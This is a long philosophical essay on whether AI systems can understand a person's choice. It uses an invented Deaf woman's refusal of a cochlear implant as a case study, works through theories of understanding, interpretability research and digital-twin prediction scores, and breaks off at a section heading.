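# Can AI Systems Understand What a Choice Means to a Person? The Limits of Machine Understanding of Lived Experience

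## What it is to understand a choice from someone's point of view

People ask AI systems about choices that matter to them, such as whether to have an operation or whether to leave a job and move back to the town where their parents live. To understand such a choice from someone's point of view is to grasp what it means to them, given what they know, have lived through, feel, value and stand to lose. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system that has lived no human life can do this. The disagreement is partly about machines, but a good deal of it is about the word "understand", which covers several different achievements even when one person understands another.

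Ana, an invented example, is 34 and has been deaf since birth. She signs, and her partner and friends are Deaf. Alisha Ahmad explains in ENT & Audiology News that the capital "D" marks a cultural identity, while a small "d" describes an audiological condition. A hospital offers Ana a cochlear implant, and she declines it. Later she types out the story for an AI system and asks whether it understands why.

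### What the implant would do for her

A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, turns it into electrical impulses and sends these through electrodes to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged parts of the ear. NIDCD, the US government's research institute on deafness, says this does not restore normal hearing. Adults who went deaf late in life can learn to match the new signals to sounds they remember, but Ana has no memory of sound.

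Doctors usually advise against implants for adults who have been profoundly deaf since before they could speak, though results vary widely. Lahlou, Daoudi and colleagues (2022), in *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients*, followed 34 such patients in Paris, who received implants at an average age of 32. After a year, 15 of them could recognise at least half the words in a quiet room with the implant alone. The other 19 had made no significant gain, and eight of those recognised no words at all. But 32 of the 34 already used spoken language before the operation, and most of the successful patients used only spoken language, so the good results hardly apply to a signer like Ana.

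Loureiro, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *Datalogging Findings in Adult Cochlear Implant Recipients Who Never Developed Intelligible Speech*, come closer to her. They reviewed the records of 59 adults in London with a diagnosis of deafness before the age of four, whose speech an untrained listener could not follow. Of these, 88% used British Sign Language. On a test of spoken sentences their average score went from 3.9% before the operation to 8.2% afterwards, just short of statistical significance. And yet they wore the thing, for 8.7 hours a day on average more than four years later. Only five had more or less given it up. (All 59 had chosen an implant, of course, which makes them a poor sample of people inclined to refuse one.)

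The medical facts do not settle whether Ana should get an implant. It would probably not let her follow speech by ear, but it might give her benefits that people in her position value. Lahlou and colleagues mention awareness of surrounding sounds and a sense of safety and self-confidence. If an AI system told her she was right to refuse because the device would be useless, it would be wrong about the device and might also misjudge what matters to her.

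One of her reasons is that she already has a life in a language she loves, among people who share it, and does not feel that it lacks a sense. Another is that she would have to go through surgery and long training for sounds that so far mean nothing to her. Real people have said similar things. Deafblind Australia's *Deafblind and deaf people say no to cochlear implants* (2026) describes Jessica Cosgrove, a 37-year-old lecturer in Australian Sign Language, who received an implant at the age of three, stopped using it a few years later and has no regrets. She calls deafness "a different way of experiencing the world".

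### Four things Ana could be asking

"Do you understand why?" can fairly be read as four different questions: could the system have predicted her refusal, can it explain the refusal by her reasons (the considerations that actually moved her), does it know what living through each of the two options would be like for her, and does it appreciate how much each option matters to her? A person can understand her choice in one of these senses but not in another.

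It is possible to predict a choice correctly without knowing the reasons for it. The hospital could have a formula that turns a few entries on a form (deaf since birth, signs, Deaf partner) into a probability of refusal. It would correctly give Ana a high probability, but it would give the same probability to another woman with the same entries who refuses because surgery terrifies her. The London records contain a real example. Among patients with early data, hours of use at three months correlated at 0.74 with hours of use years later, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Loureiro and colleagues can therefore forecast fairly well who will go on wearing an implant, but they end their paper by calling for research into why people who gain nothing in speech wear it so faithfully.

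Someone can also explain a choice they could not predict. A friend who has talked a decision over with Ana for months may know every consideration on both sides and still not know what she will choose. Once Ana has decided, the friend can say what made the difference.

Getting someone's reasons right takes more than finding plausible ones. The interview study *What makes someone choose cochlear implantation?* found that living context and support, available information and social identity influence how eligible adults in England weigh the risks and benefits. *Cochlear implant nonuse* (Salehomoum, 2020) reports identity and linguistic preference and ease as factors among deaf adults who gave up their implants. These findings suggest possible reasons, but they don't show which were Ana's. Nor should anyone assume that she is following a rule of her community. The National Association of the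 Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026), a statement against using gene therapy to change hearing status, describes Deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority and rejects the idea that being Deaf is a pathology. Yet the Canadian Association of the Deaf states that implants in autonomous deaf adults do not concern it, and reserves its objections for the treatment of young children. Ana could therefore share her friends' whole outlook and still have accepted an implant.

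Knowing what the options would be like is different again. A hearing audiologist may recite Ana's reasons faultlessly and have no idea what it is like to live in sign or to hear through electrodes. A man who went deaf at fifty and then got an implant knows what it sounds like to him, but he may find Ana's refusal baffling. Cosgrove remembers that when the clinic switched on her implant, she screamed that her ear hurt, and her mother kept telling her that it was all good. Her mother knew a great deal about sound, but this did not help her understand what was happening to her daughter.

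Ana herself has never heard anything, so she does not know what one of her two options would be like either. It would be strange to conclude that she doesn't understand her own refusal, although the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that such gaps pose a problem for the usual account of rational choice.

Understanding a choice also means understanding how much each thing matters to the person. A doctor can correctly list "sign language, partner, friends" and still treat them all as minor inconveniences compared with the benefit of hearing. In *Deaf Identity Under Pressure*, a study based on interviews with Deaf people in Iceland, a man named Sverrir says that among Deaf people he does not have to keep explaining what it is to be Deaf. Appreciating this means seeing how even a slight threat to that ease might outweigh a considerable medical benefit. An outsider could miss this by treating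 his remark as a liking for familiar company. Writing in *ENT & Audiology News*, Ahmad criticises the same failing in clinical training, where doctors learn to offer the best available intervention but less often learn to ask what it means to the patient. A hearing mother who has watched her daughter for thirty years might judge correctly how much these things matter to her without knowing what deafness is like from the inside.

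Evidence that a machine has one of these abilities is weak evidence that it has another. A system might predict the choices of people like Ana very accurately, but we would have to investigate separately whether it knows her reasons or has any sense of how much they matter to her.

### Explaining events and understanding people

The idea that human actions need their own method of study is much older than computers. Its best-known defender is Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A natural scientist explains an event by applying a law, for example that a pipe burst because water expands when it freezes. Dilthey thought that historians and biographers seek *Verstehen*, or "understanding", instead. They treat what people say, do and make as expressions of a life, and try to work out what these meant to the people living it. According to the Stanford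 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, Dilthey held that the human sciences aim to understand lived experience, *Erlebnis*, rather than to explain "outer" experience.

*The Ongoing Challenges of Hearing Loss*, a 2025 review, cites estimates that more than 90% of marriages in the Deaf community are between its members. Ana's household fits this pattern. Someone who knew this figure and a hundred others like it would still not know what she sees in her partner, or why the thought of an implant bothers her when they are together.

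Dilthey hoped to secure understanding "from within" against "romantic caprice and skeptical subjectivity", so he relied on a method rather than on telepathy or gut feeling. In this method, which he took over from earlier scholars, an interpreter reads the parts in the light of the whole and then corrects the picture of the whole in the light of the parts. Suppose Ana says that an implant would only make her tired. On its own, the remark sounds like a worry about effort. If it turns out that she spent much of her childhood in speech lessons, this remark and several other things she has said sound different.

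Some decades before Dilthey, Friedrich Schleiermacher said an interpreter should aim to understand a text "just as well or even better than its creator". By that standard, Ana's own account of her refusal is indispensable evidence, but it is not conclusive. A friend might notice that the first reason she gives is not the one that moves her. Later thinkers in the tradition, above all Hans-Georg Gadamer, added that the interpreter also reads from a position shaped by history.

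Lawlike explanation and *Verstehen* both go beyond knowing a fact. A receptionist who reads "declined, cultural reasons" in Ana's file learns a fact from a good source, but she still understands very little. To understand the refusal, she would have to grasp how Ana's language, partner and expectations bear on it, and what would change if one of them were different. She has no way to work out whether Ana would still refuse if her partner had an implant, or if Ana could try the sounds for a week without surgery. Understanding also comes in degrees, unlike knowing that Ana declined. Some philosophers hold that understanding is nothing more than abilities of this kind, to explain, predict and answer what-if questions. Understanding in this sense is called functional understanding.

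### Consciousness, function and the language model

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. For Ana, there is something it is like to feel the floor vibrate as a lorry goes by, or to follow three people signing at once across a dinner table. Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what such an experience is like for the one who has it. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system is phenomenally conscious.

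Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it connects with other states, regardless of the material involved. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. A functionalist can therefore accept that a machine understands Ana, provided that its internal states play the role that understanding plays in people. Functionalism by itself leaves open whether the states of any present system do so. Many functionalists think that a system with the right organisation would also have felt experience. Their critics reply that a system could have all of that organisation and feel nothing.

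The system Ana writes to is most likely a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After a vast number of these steps, the developers train the model further on sample answers and on rewards from human ratings or automatic checks, until it responds as an assistant. When Ana writes, the model receives her message as tokens, along with the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any notes or documents the software adds. Many current models also take in images and sound, converted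 to numbers. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed during the conversation.

The model's information about deaf lives, then, comes from what other people have recorded and whatever Ana tells it. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of "lived experience" as personal knowledge that comes from first-hand involvement "rather than through representations constructed by other people". By that definition, the model has no lived experience of deafness. A hearing novelist who has read everything on the subject has none either, yet people sometimes credit such novelists with understanding.

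### Three kinds of limit

When somebody says that an AI system cannot understand Ana's choice, the "cannot" may be of quite different strengths.

Ahmad cites research on Australian newspapers in which 80% of the articles on cochlear implants presented them as straightforwardly beneficial, with the Deaf community's view largely absent. A model that had learned about implants mainly from such writing might well treat Ana's refusal as a mistake to correct gently. This would be a practical limit that better data, training or prompting could remove. More writing by Deaf signers might be enough, or a few paragraphs from Ana. Gautam and colleagues propose a remedy for this kind of limit, a framework in which developers draw on people's lived experience throughout the design and evaluation of AI systems to complement data-driven methods.

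Other limits would remain however much a system read. A system without phenomenal consciousness, for example, has never felt tired after a day of trying to lip-read, and reading more descriptions of tiredness will not change that. These limits come from the kind of system it is, and they last only as long as it lacks some feature, such as consciousness, a body or something of its own at stake. It is disputed whether today's models lack consciousness and whether understanding Ana requires it.

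Some limits on understanding a person's point of view apply to every interpreter, human or machine, who has not lived that person's life. According to the National Deaf Children's Society's *How does a cochlear implant work?*, nobody can know exactly what the world sounds like to someone using an implant. Simulations exist, and wearers who once heard naturally often describe the sound as robotic or tinny, but they are comparing it with a memory that a person deaf from birth does not have.

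People who argue about AI often confuse one of these limits with another. No language model has ever been deaf, but neither has Ana's surgeon. If the surgeon can still come to understand her refusal, in at least some of the four senses, then anyone who argues that a model can't because it has never been deaf has to say what else it lacks.

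## Understanding as an ability that needs no experience

Functional understanding of a choice comes from seeing how the choice depends on other things. The idea is old. Jonathan Lear, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that for Aristotle, to understand a thing was to grasp its cause or explanation. This kind of understanding doesn't require lived experience. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed without having lived through a collapse. If people can understand one another's choices in the same way, a language model's lack of a human life may matter much less than it seems.

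### Six abilities, tried on Ana

According to the philosopher Alison Hills in "Understanding Why" (2016), understanding why Ana refused takes more than a correct belief about her reasons. You must also have the relationship between the reasons and the refusal "under your control". Hills breaks this control down into six abilities, all of which a language model can attempt.

1. Follow an explanation that somebody else gives. Ana types that her partner signs too, "so you can imagine what dinner is like". The model has to treat the remark as part of her explanation, and current models usually manage this.
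2. Explain the refusal in one's own words. A model could write that the hospital was asking Ana to swap easy evenings at home for months of drills. Paraphrase comes cheaply to a system trained on text, so this shows little by itself.
3. Infer the refusal from the reasons. Someone describes Ana's life and outlook to the model but leaves out her decision, and the model should conclude that she will probably decline.
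4. Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case. If a woman went deaf at fifty, has only hearing friends and misses her children's voices, the model should expect her to accept.
5. Supply the right reasons, given only the refusal. This is hard for anyone, since fear of surgery would explain a refusal just as well. A sensible model would offer a few possibilities and ask.
6. Supply the right reasons in a similar case. A friend of Ana's, also deaf since birth, stops wearing her implant after two years. Ana's story suggests what to ask the friend (did the sounds ever come to mean anything?), but a model that simply handed her Ana's reasons would fail.

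What-if questions draw on several of these abilities at once. Suppose Ana asks whether she would have decided differently if her partner could hear. A system that only lists "Deaf partner" as a reason for refusing will remove that reason and answer that she would have been more likely to accept. A better answer would start from why the partner mattered to the decision. Ana values having a shared language at home, and she would still have one with a hearing partner who signed well. If the partner spoke and did not sign, following speech would be worth far more to her, but the device would still probably not let her do it. So she would probably still have refused, though perhaps less happily. Ana can check this answer against her own sense of the matter, and the reasoning doesn't require having been deaf.

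Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports wide agreement that understanding why something is so partly consists in being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. Many philosophers have concluded that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to swim. Sullivan thinks they are mistaken and that these are the same cognitive abilities we use in ordinary knowledge of facts. If she is right, it becomes harder to argue that a person can understand a refusal only by having made one, as people learn to swim only by swimming.

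### Does the model believe any of it?

Hills still requires belief, which many people think language models lack. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had an answer to this long before language models existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that we predict and explain some systems best by taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. One could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or code, but in practice one assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and asks what a good player would do. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across a great variety of situations, the system has beliefs, and that having beliefs requires nothing more.

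Ana's case calls for the stance twice. The model has to take it towards Ana, by working out what someone with her beliefs and desires would do, and we take it towards the model when we say that it believes she refused because of her life in sign. Attributing that belief to the model is worthwhile if it helps us predict what the model will write next, for instance that it will not readily suggest a second clinic.

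People also take this stance when they shouldn't. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, credited it with understanding and empathy because of very superficial cues. Freire and colleagues call the general tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. A defender of Dennett can reply that the stance soon fails with ELIZA because a few what-if questions would expose it, whereas a language model keeps giving answers that make sense. Cappelen and Dever draw much the same contrast. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a system that stays consistent might only be producing a stronger illusion.

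I think the second objection assumes something Dennett denies, that there is a further fact for the illusion to be about. But most people do not share Dennett's view, and they will want to know what is going on inside.

### What happens inside

A system could in principle pass every test described so far by looking up stored answers in a huge table. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models don't work this way, or not only this way. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, a young field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and look for three levels of it.

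At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of very many dimensions. Through training, certain directions in that space come to represent particular concepts, and researchers call such a direction a feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the bridge came up in different languages, in oblique descriptions and in pictures. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. The feature therefore helped to produce talk of the bridge as well as accompanying it. The team found millions of other features, including some for emotional expressions.

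The middle level is keeping track of a situation. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it produced legal moves even in openings they had held back from training. They then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered the model's internal record of a disc, it proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

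At the top level, a model finds a rule that covers many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the new ones right. The researchers found that the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, which wrap round automatically after a full circle.

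The Othello result matters most for Ana. Her conversation with the model is like the list of moves, and her situation is like the board. If she mentions, forty messages in, that her partner can hear after all, a system that kept track of her situation would revise everything that depended on her partner's hearing. But Othello has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves determine the state of every square. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to a laboratory fruit fly and warn against extending the finding to the open-ended world. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when shortcuts were enough.

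They think language models mix such shortcuts with the more impressive machinery, so one should ask which mechanism is responsible in a particular case. If Ana asked a model her question about a hearing partner, she could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had worked it out from a representation of her circumstances or had produced it because stories about deaf women and implants tend to go that way.

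### Seeing what was good in it

A correct explanation of a choice can still leave it looking pointless. *Stephen Grimm, Associate Professor of Philosophy at Fordham University* (Bucknell Philosophy, 2014), a lecture notice, includes an abstract in which Grimm asks whether understanding people requires an appeal to values or goods, in addition to the causes, mechanisms and laws we use to understand the natural world. He later developed the idea that understanding a person can involve seeing what they chose as good. A hospital manager might be able to trace Ana's refusal to her schooling and her friends, and might have predicted it, but still not see why anyone would want a life in sign language. By Grimm's standard, he would be missing something even though he has the causes right.

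In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, O'Brien makes a related argument against Grimm's view that the humanities and the sciences are largely continuous. Using examples from Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction, she argues that readers gain one kind of understanding of the people in such books only by evaluating their actions and asking whether their reasons were good.

A language model can do a fair amount of this. It can describe what was good about the life Ana kept, and defend her refusal to a relative who calls it stubborn. It can also distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If she had refused because she had read that implants make one's future children deaf, the model should point out that this is false, not present the mistake as a cultural value. It remains unclear whether "taking something to be good" means judging that it is good, which might be one more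 ability, or being drawn to it in some way.

Psychologists have tests for a related skill, understanding emotions. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave standard tests of emotional intelligence to several widely used language models. A typical multiple-choice question describes a short scene and asks what the person in it most likely feels, or what they could do that would help most. The test's designers decide which answer is right based on a theory of emotion or expert judgement. On average, the models did better than the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. The team also had one of the models write new questions, which people found about as hard as the originals.

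This is fairly good evidence that the models can identify which emotions people usually feel in given circumstances. But a question with one correct answer can only test what most people would feel. Suppose a test described a deaf woman whose doctor offers her a device for hearing, and listed "hopeful" among the answers. Many test designers would probably mark "hopeful" as correct, so Ana would be marked wrong for answering truthfully about her own feelings. A high score also does not show whether a model could follow a real person through a long conversation in which she changes her mind, or whether it feels anything when it picks the right answer.

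### The man in the room

John Searle devised the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980 to argue against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) describes the setup. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He matches the shapes against his rules and passes back other shapes, which the people outside read as a fluent speaker's answers. He understands nothing of the story. Searle concludes that a computer, which does the same thing, does not understand the story by running the program either. If the story were Ana's, the people outside could receive a perceptive reply that nobody inside had understood.

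The usual response is that any understanding would belong to the whole system. Searle is only one part of it, and nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole rulebook, leave the room and still know no Chinese. His critics reply that the memorised program might support an understanding that he has no access to. Nunes and Antunes sharpen the response by imagining that the rulebook describes a complete simulation of a bilingual person. The man following the rulebook is then only one component of the simulation, so we cannot infer from his ignorance of Chinese that the simulated person does not understand it.

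Searle also said that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Nunes and Antunes reply that artificial hearts pump blood even though they are made of different material from natural ones. They adopt the philosopher David Chalmers's principle that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on functional organisation. The ability to work out what Ana would do if her partner could hear plausibly depends only on functional organisation, as an artificial heart's pumping does. What it is like to live in sign may depend on something more, as a storm's wetness does. Searle's room therefore gives little reason to deny functional understanding, but the replies do not show that any actual system has it. Nunes and Antunes say that an apparent command of a language is not sufficient.

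### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a different worry in their 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU". They imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between the form and something outside language.

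In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) tries to turn this kind of worry into something close to a proof. He treats a language as a mapping *L* from a set of concepts *K* to a set of words *W*. Speakers learn the concepts, the words and the mapping. A language model gets only the words and a table *P*, which gives the probability of each word in each context. Nissani then supposes a second community, in a different world, whose concepts *K′* have nothing in common with ours but whose words and probabilities are the same. A model trained on *P* would have no information about whether "implant" stood for our concept or theirs. Nissani argues that its words therefore have no connection to any meaning.

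The weak step is the claim that such a second community is possible. Nissani defends it with the truism that what exists is possible. But *P*'s existence in our world shows only that *P* is compatible with our concepts, not that a world without deafness, partners or surgery could produce the same probabilities across all the sentences people have written about these things.

It is also unclear what has to happen in a speaker's own head for their words to have meaning. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still meant elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference. A model learns from text written by people who used "implant" to mean implants, as Ana does, so perhaps it gets its meanings from other people, as Putnam did. Bender and Koller's defenders would say that Putnam had at least seen trees, which is a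 fair point against a system trained on text alone but a weaker one against the many current models that also take in pictures and sound. In the bear example, the octopus fails because it cannot deal with something new, and researchers can test a real model for that by giving it a situation nobody has written about.

### Two doubts about thinking and knowing

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are by nature rational, in the sense that they respond correctly to their evidence, and ChatGPT would not be rational in this sense if it had thoughts. If they are right, ChatGPT has no beliefs and so lacks understanding on Hills's account, however good its answers are.

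The argument depends on how much rationality a thinker needs. If the premise demands perfect rationality, it implies that even Ana's surgeon does not think, since people often ignore evidence. If it demands only that a thinker respond to evidence well enough and often enough, then whether a model does so is partly an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models. A defender of Stoljar and Zhang can say that human failures are lapses in a creature built to track the truth, whereas a language model first learned to continue text. Beckmann and Queloz provide some material for a reply, since Othello-GPT also learned only to predict the next move and ended up tracking the board. But evidence from a game does not settle what the model in Ana's conversation is responding to.

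Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul are more conciliatory and grant language models *instrumental knowledge*, which they define by a set of abilities to perform tasks. They contrast it with the *worldly knowledge* that people ordinarily have. Cognitive scientists often explain worldly knowledge by structured models of objects, people and causes, which we can use for purposes we had not thought of when we learned them. Yildirim and Paul allow that language models may recover some worldly knowledge, to the degree that it helps with their tasks. On their view, a model that had learned to discuss implants well might still lack a representation of Ana's life that it could use for a very different question, such as where she should sit at a wedding.

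This objection seems the most useful because it gives us something to look for, namely how far the abilities extend. If a model could apply what it had learned about Ana in the case of the implant to the wedding, and then to whether she would enjoy a job in another country, it would be hard to keep calling its knowledge merely instrumental. The label would fit if the model needed to be given the relevant facts each time.

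Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that meaning and responsibility stay on the human side of a conversation with a language model, whatever the model can do. To make a claim, he holds, is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and for which they can hold the speaker to account. People can do this to one another, but nobody can do it to a model. If a model wrongly tells Ana that she refused out of loyalty to her friends, she is the one who has to notice the error and live with any consequences. This is a good reason for her not to treat the model as she would treat a friend who had said the same thing. It is less clear that it bears on whether the model's explanation was a good one, since a stranger who writes anonymously, and whom nobody can hold to account, may still have understood her.

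### Knowing that it matters

Suppose a model has all six of Hills's abilities, can apply them to weddings and jobs abroad, and ranks Ana's reasons correctly. When asked how much her ease among Deaf people matters to her, the model says it matters enormously, and it can predict which sacrifices she would make to keep it. Does the model appreciate how much this ease matters to her, or does it only know that it matters enormously?

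A person can learn to explain a joke without finding it funny. He might know that it is very funny only because the whole room is laughing. With study, he could learn to say which line would get the laugh and why the joke would fail in a different order. He would then have most of the abilities Hills requires, but we would still hesitate to say that he gets the joke. A functionalist will ask what the people who laugh can do that he can't. Perhaps they notice an opening for a joke when nobody has asked for one, or sense that the timing is wrong before they can say why. These are also abilities, and an AI system might acquire them.

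In Ana's case, the corresponding abilities would show up when nobody was asking about her reasons. A doctor might have "sign language: very important" in his notes and consult it only when he reached that line on the form. Her mother would bring up sign language unasked when the conversation turned to moving house, and would still give it weight after an hour of sensible arguments on the other side. A model that behaved like the mother in all such situations would have far more than a correct note. Anyone who still thought something was missing would have to say what it was. They might say that the model lacks the feel of the life Ana is protecting, or that nothing matters to the model itself, as the philosopher John Haugeland complained of computers in general.

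## Predicting what a particular person would choose

The hospital's formula would give the same forecast for every woman whose form looked like Ana's. Researchers are now building systems that try to answer as one particular person would, and often call them *digital twins*. A twin that could predict what Ana would choose, about implants and much else, might seem to understand her. To judge whether it does, we first need to know how good such predictions are, and the published scores are easy to misread.

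### Building a stand-in for one person

A twin starts from a record of the person, and the records in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) are unusually rich. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The average transcript was about 6,500 words. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

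In the simplest method, the researchers use the model without further training. They put the transcript into the prompt, tell the model to imitate this person, and give it up to four survey questions at a time. The model then outputs the answer it predicts the person would have ticked for each question. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a specialised set of examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on the records of other participants, together with those participants' answers to the same questions the model would later be given.

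The researchers must also keep the answers out of the input. If Ana had told the interviewer that she would never have an implant, a twin that predicted her refusal would only be repeating her. Park and colleagues therefore compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped. Participants still stated the answers to about one question in ten in another context, and said enough to infer the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on what similar people tend to say.

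Developers can sometimes use existing survey data instead of a special interview. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 people from a German survey that has been running for 41 years. When the prompt included all the available information, the models made better predictions from the raw list of a person's past answers than from a written summary of what the person was like.

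### The patient who cannot be asked

Doctors would have an obvious use for a system that reliably predicts what a particular patient would choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. In many countries the people deciding for her are supposed to choose as she would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgment*.

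Ethicists had already proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a public survey about hypothetical treatments to infer a patient's wishes from her age, sex and similar facts. Critics objected that this would treat S as a typical young woman and ignore her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, transcribed conversations with doctors, questionnaire answers and perhaps her choices in a game designed to reveal her values. Developers could train the model on the medically relevant material more often than on, say, her shopping history. The P4 would then predict which treatment she would want, how she would want the decision made (including how far to involve her family), and how strong and certain these preferences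 were.

Nobody had tested such a system when Earp and colleagues proposed it. The nearest thing to a test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 system's accuracy as up to 70.6%. Its developers included Starke and Jox, who had criticized the P4. But they used other machine-learning methods, so the result is little evidence of how well a language model trained on one patient's emails would perform. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still developing their own prototype.

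The natural comparison for the 70.6% figure is the accuracy of relatives, who make most of these decisions now. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of that accuracy. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, and each patient's surrogate (the person who would decide for them) separately guessed the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and those chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law.

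Whether the pair had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand also made no significant difference. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably more accurate guesses. Still, if a long-married spouse who has discussed ventilators with the patient is right about 68% of the time, 70% looks respectable for a machine.

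However, a percentage like this can be nearly uninformative when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates correctly guessed whether the patient would want a standard drug treatment in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right more often. The study also reported kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across four such scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. So comparing 70.6% with 68% is little help in judging who knows patients better, unless both figures come from the same questions and we know how often the most common answer would have been right.

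### What a score of 0.85 hides

Researchers who build twins usually adjust for people's inconsistency. Suppose Ana answers 100 survey questions and her twin matches 68 of her answers. Two weeks later she answers the questions again and repeats 80 of her earlier answers. It seems unfair to expect the twin to agree with Ana more often than she agrees with herself, so the researchers divide 68% by 80% to get a normalised accuracy of 0.85. A score of 1 means the twin matches her as often as she matches herself.

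A score of 0.85 can overstate how much the twin knows about Ana. Suppose she gave the most popular answer on 60 of the questions. A twin that knew nothing about her and always gave the most popular answer would score 0.75. Knowing Ana could raise the number of matches from 60 to 80, and her twin gained eight of those 20 points.

The ratio also goes up when the person is less consistent. If Ana had repeated only 70 of her answers, the same twin would have scored 0.97 without predicting her answers any better. Every question counts equally, so the twin's 32 misses could include the question about the implant.

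Park and colleagues report the score from always predicting the most popular answer, so this calculation can be done for real people. Their revised results use Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026. When participants retook the General Social Survey after two weeks, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages.

| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap between the popular answer and the person's own consistency |
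|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer only | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

The interview helps considerably with these predictions, while demographic facts barely help. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well as the full transcripts (68.7%), so the benefit doesn't come mainly from capturing how the person talks. Closing two-thirds of the gap is impressive, but three of the researchers declared that they co-founded a company that sells this kind of simulation.

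### When the questions are new

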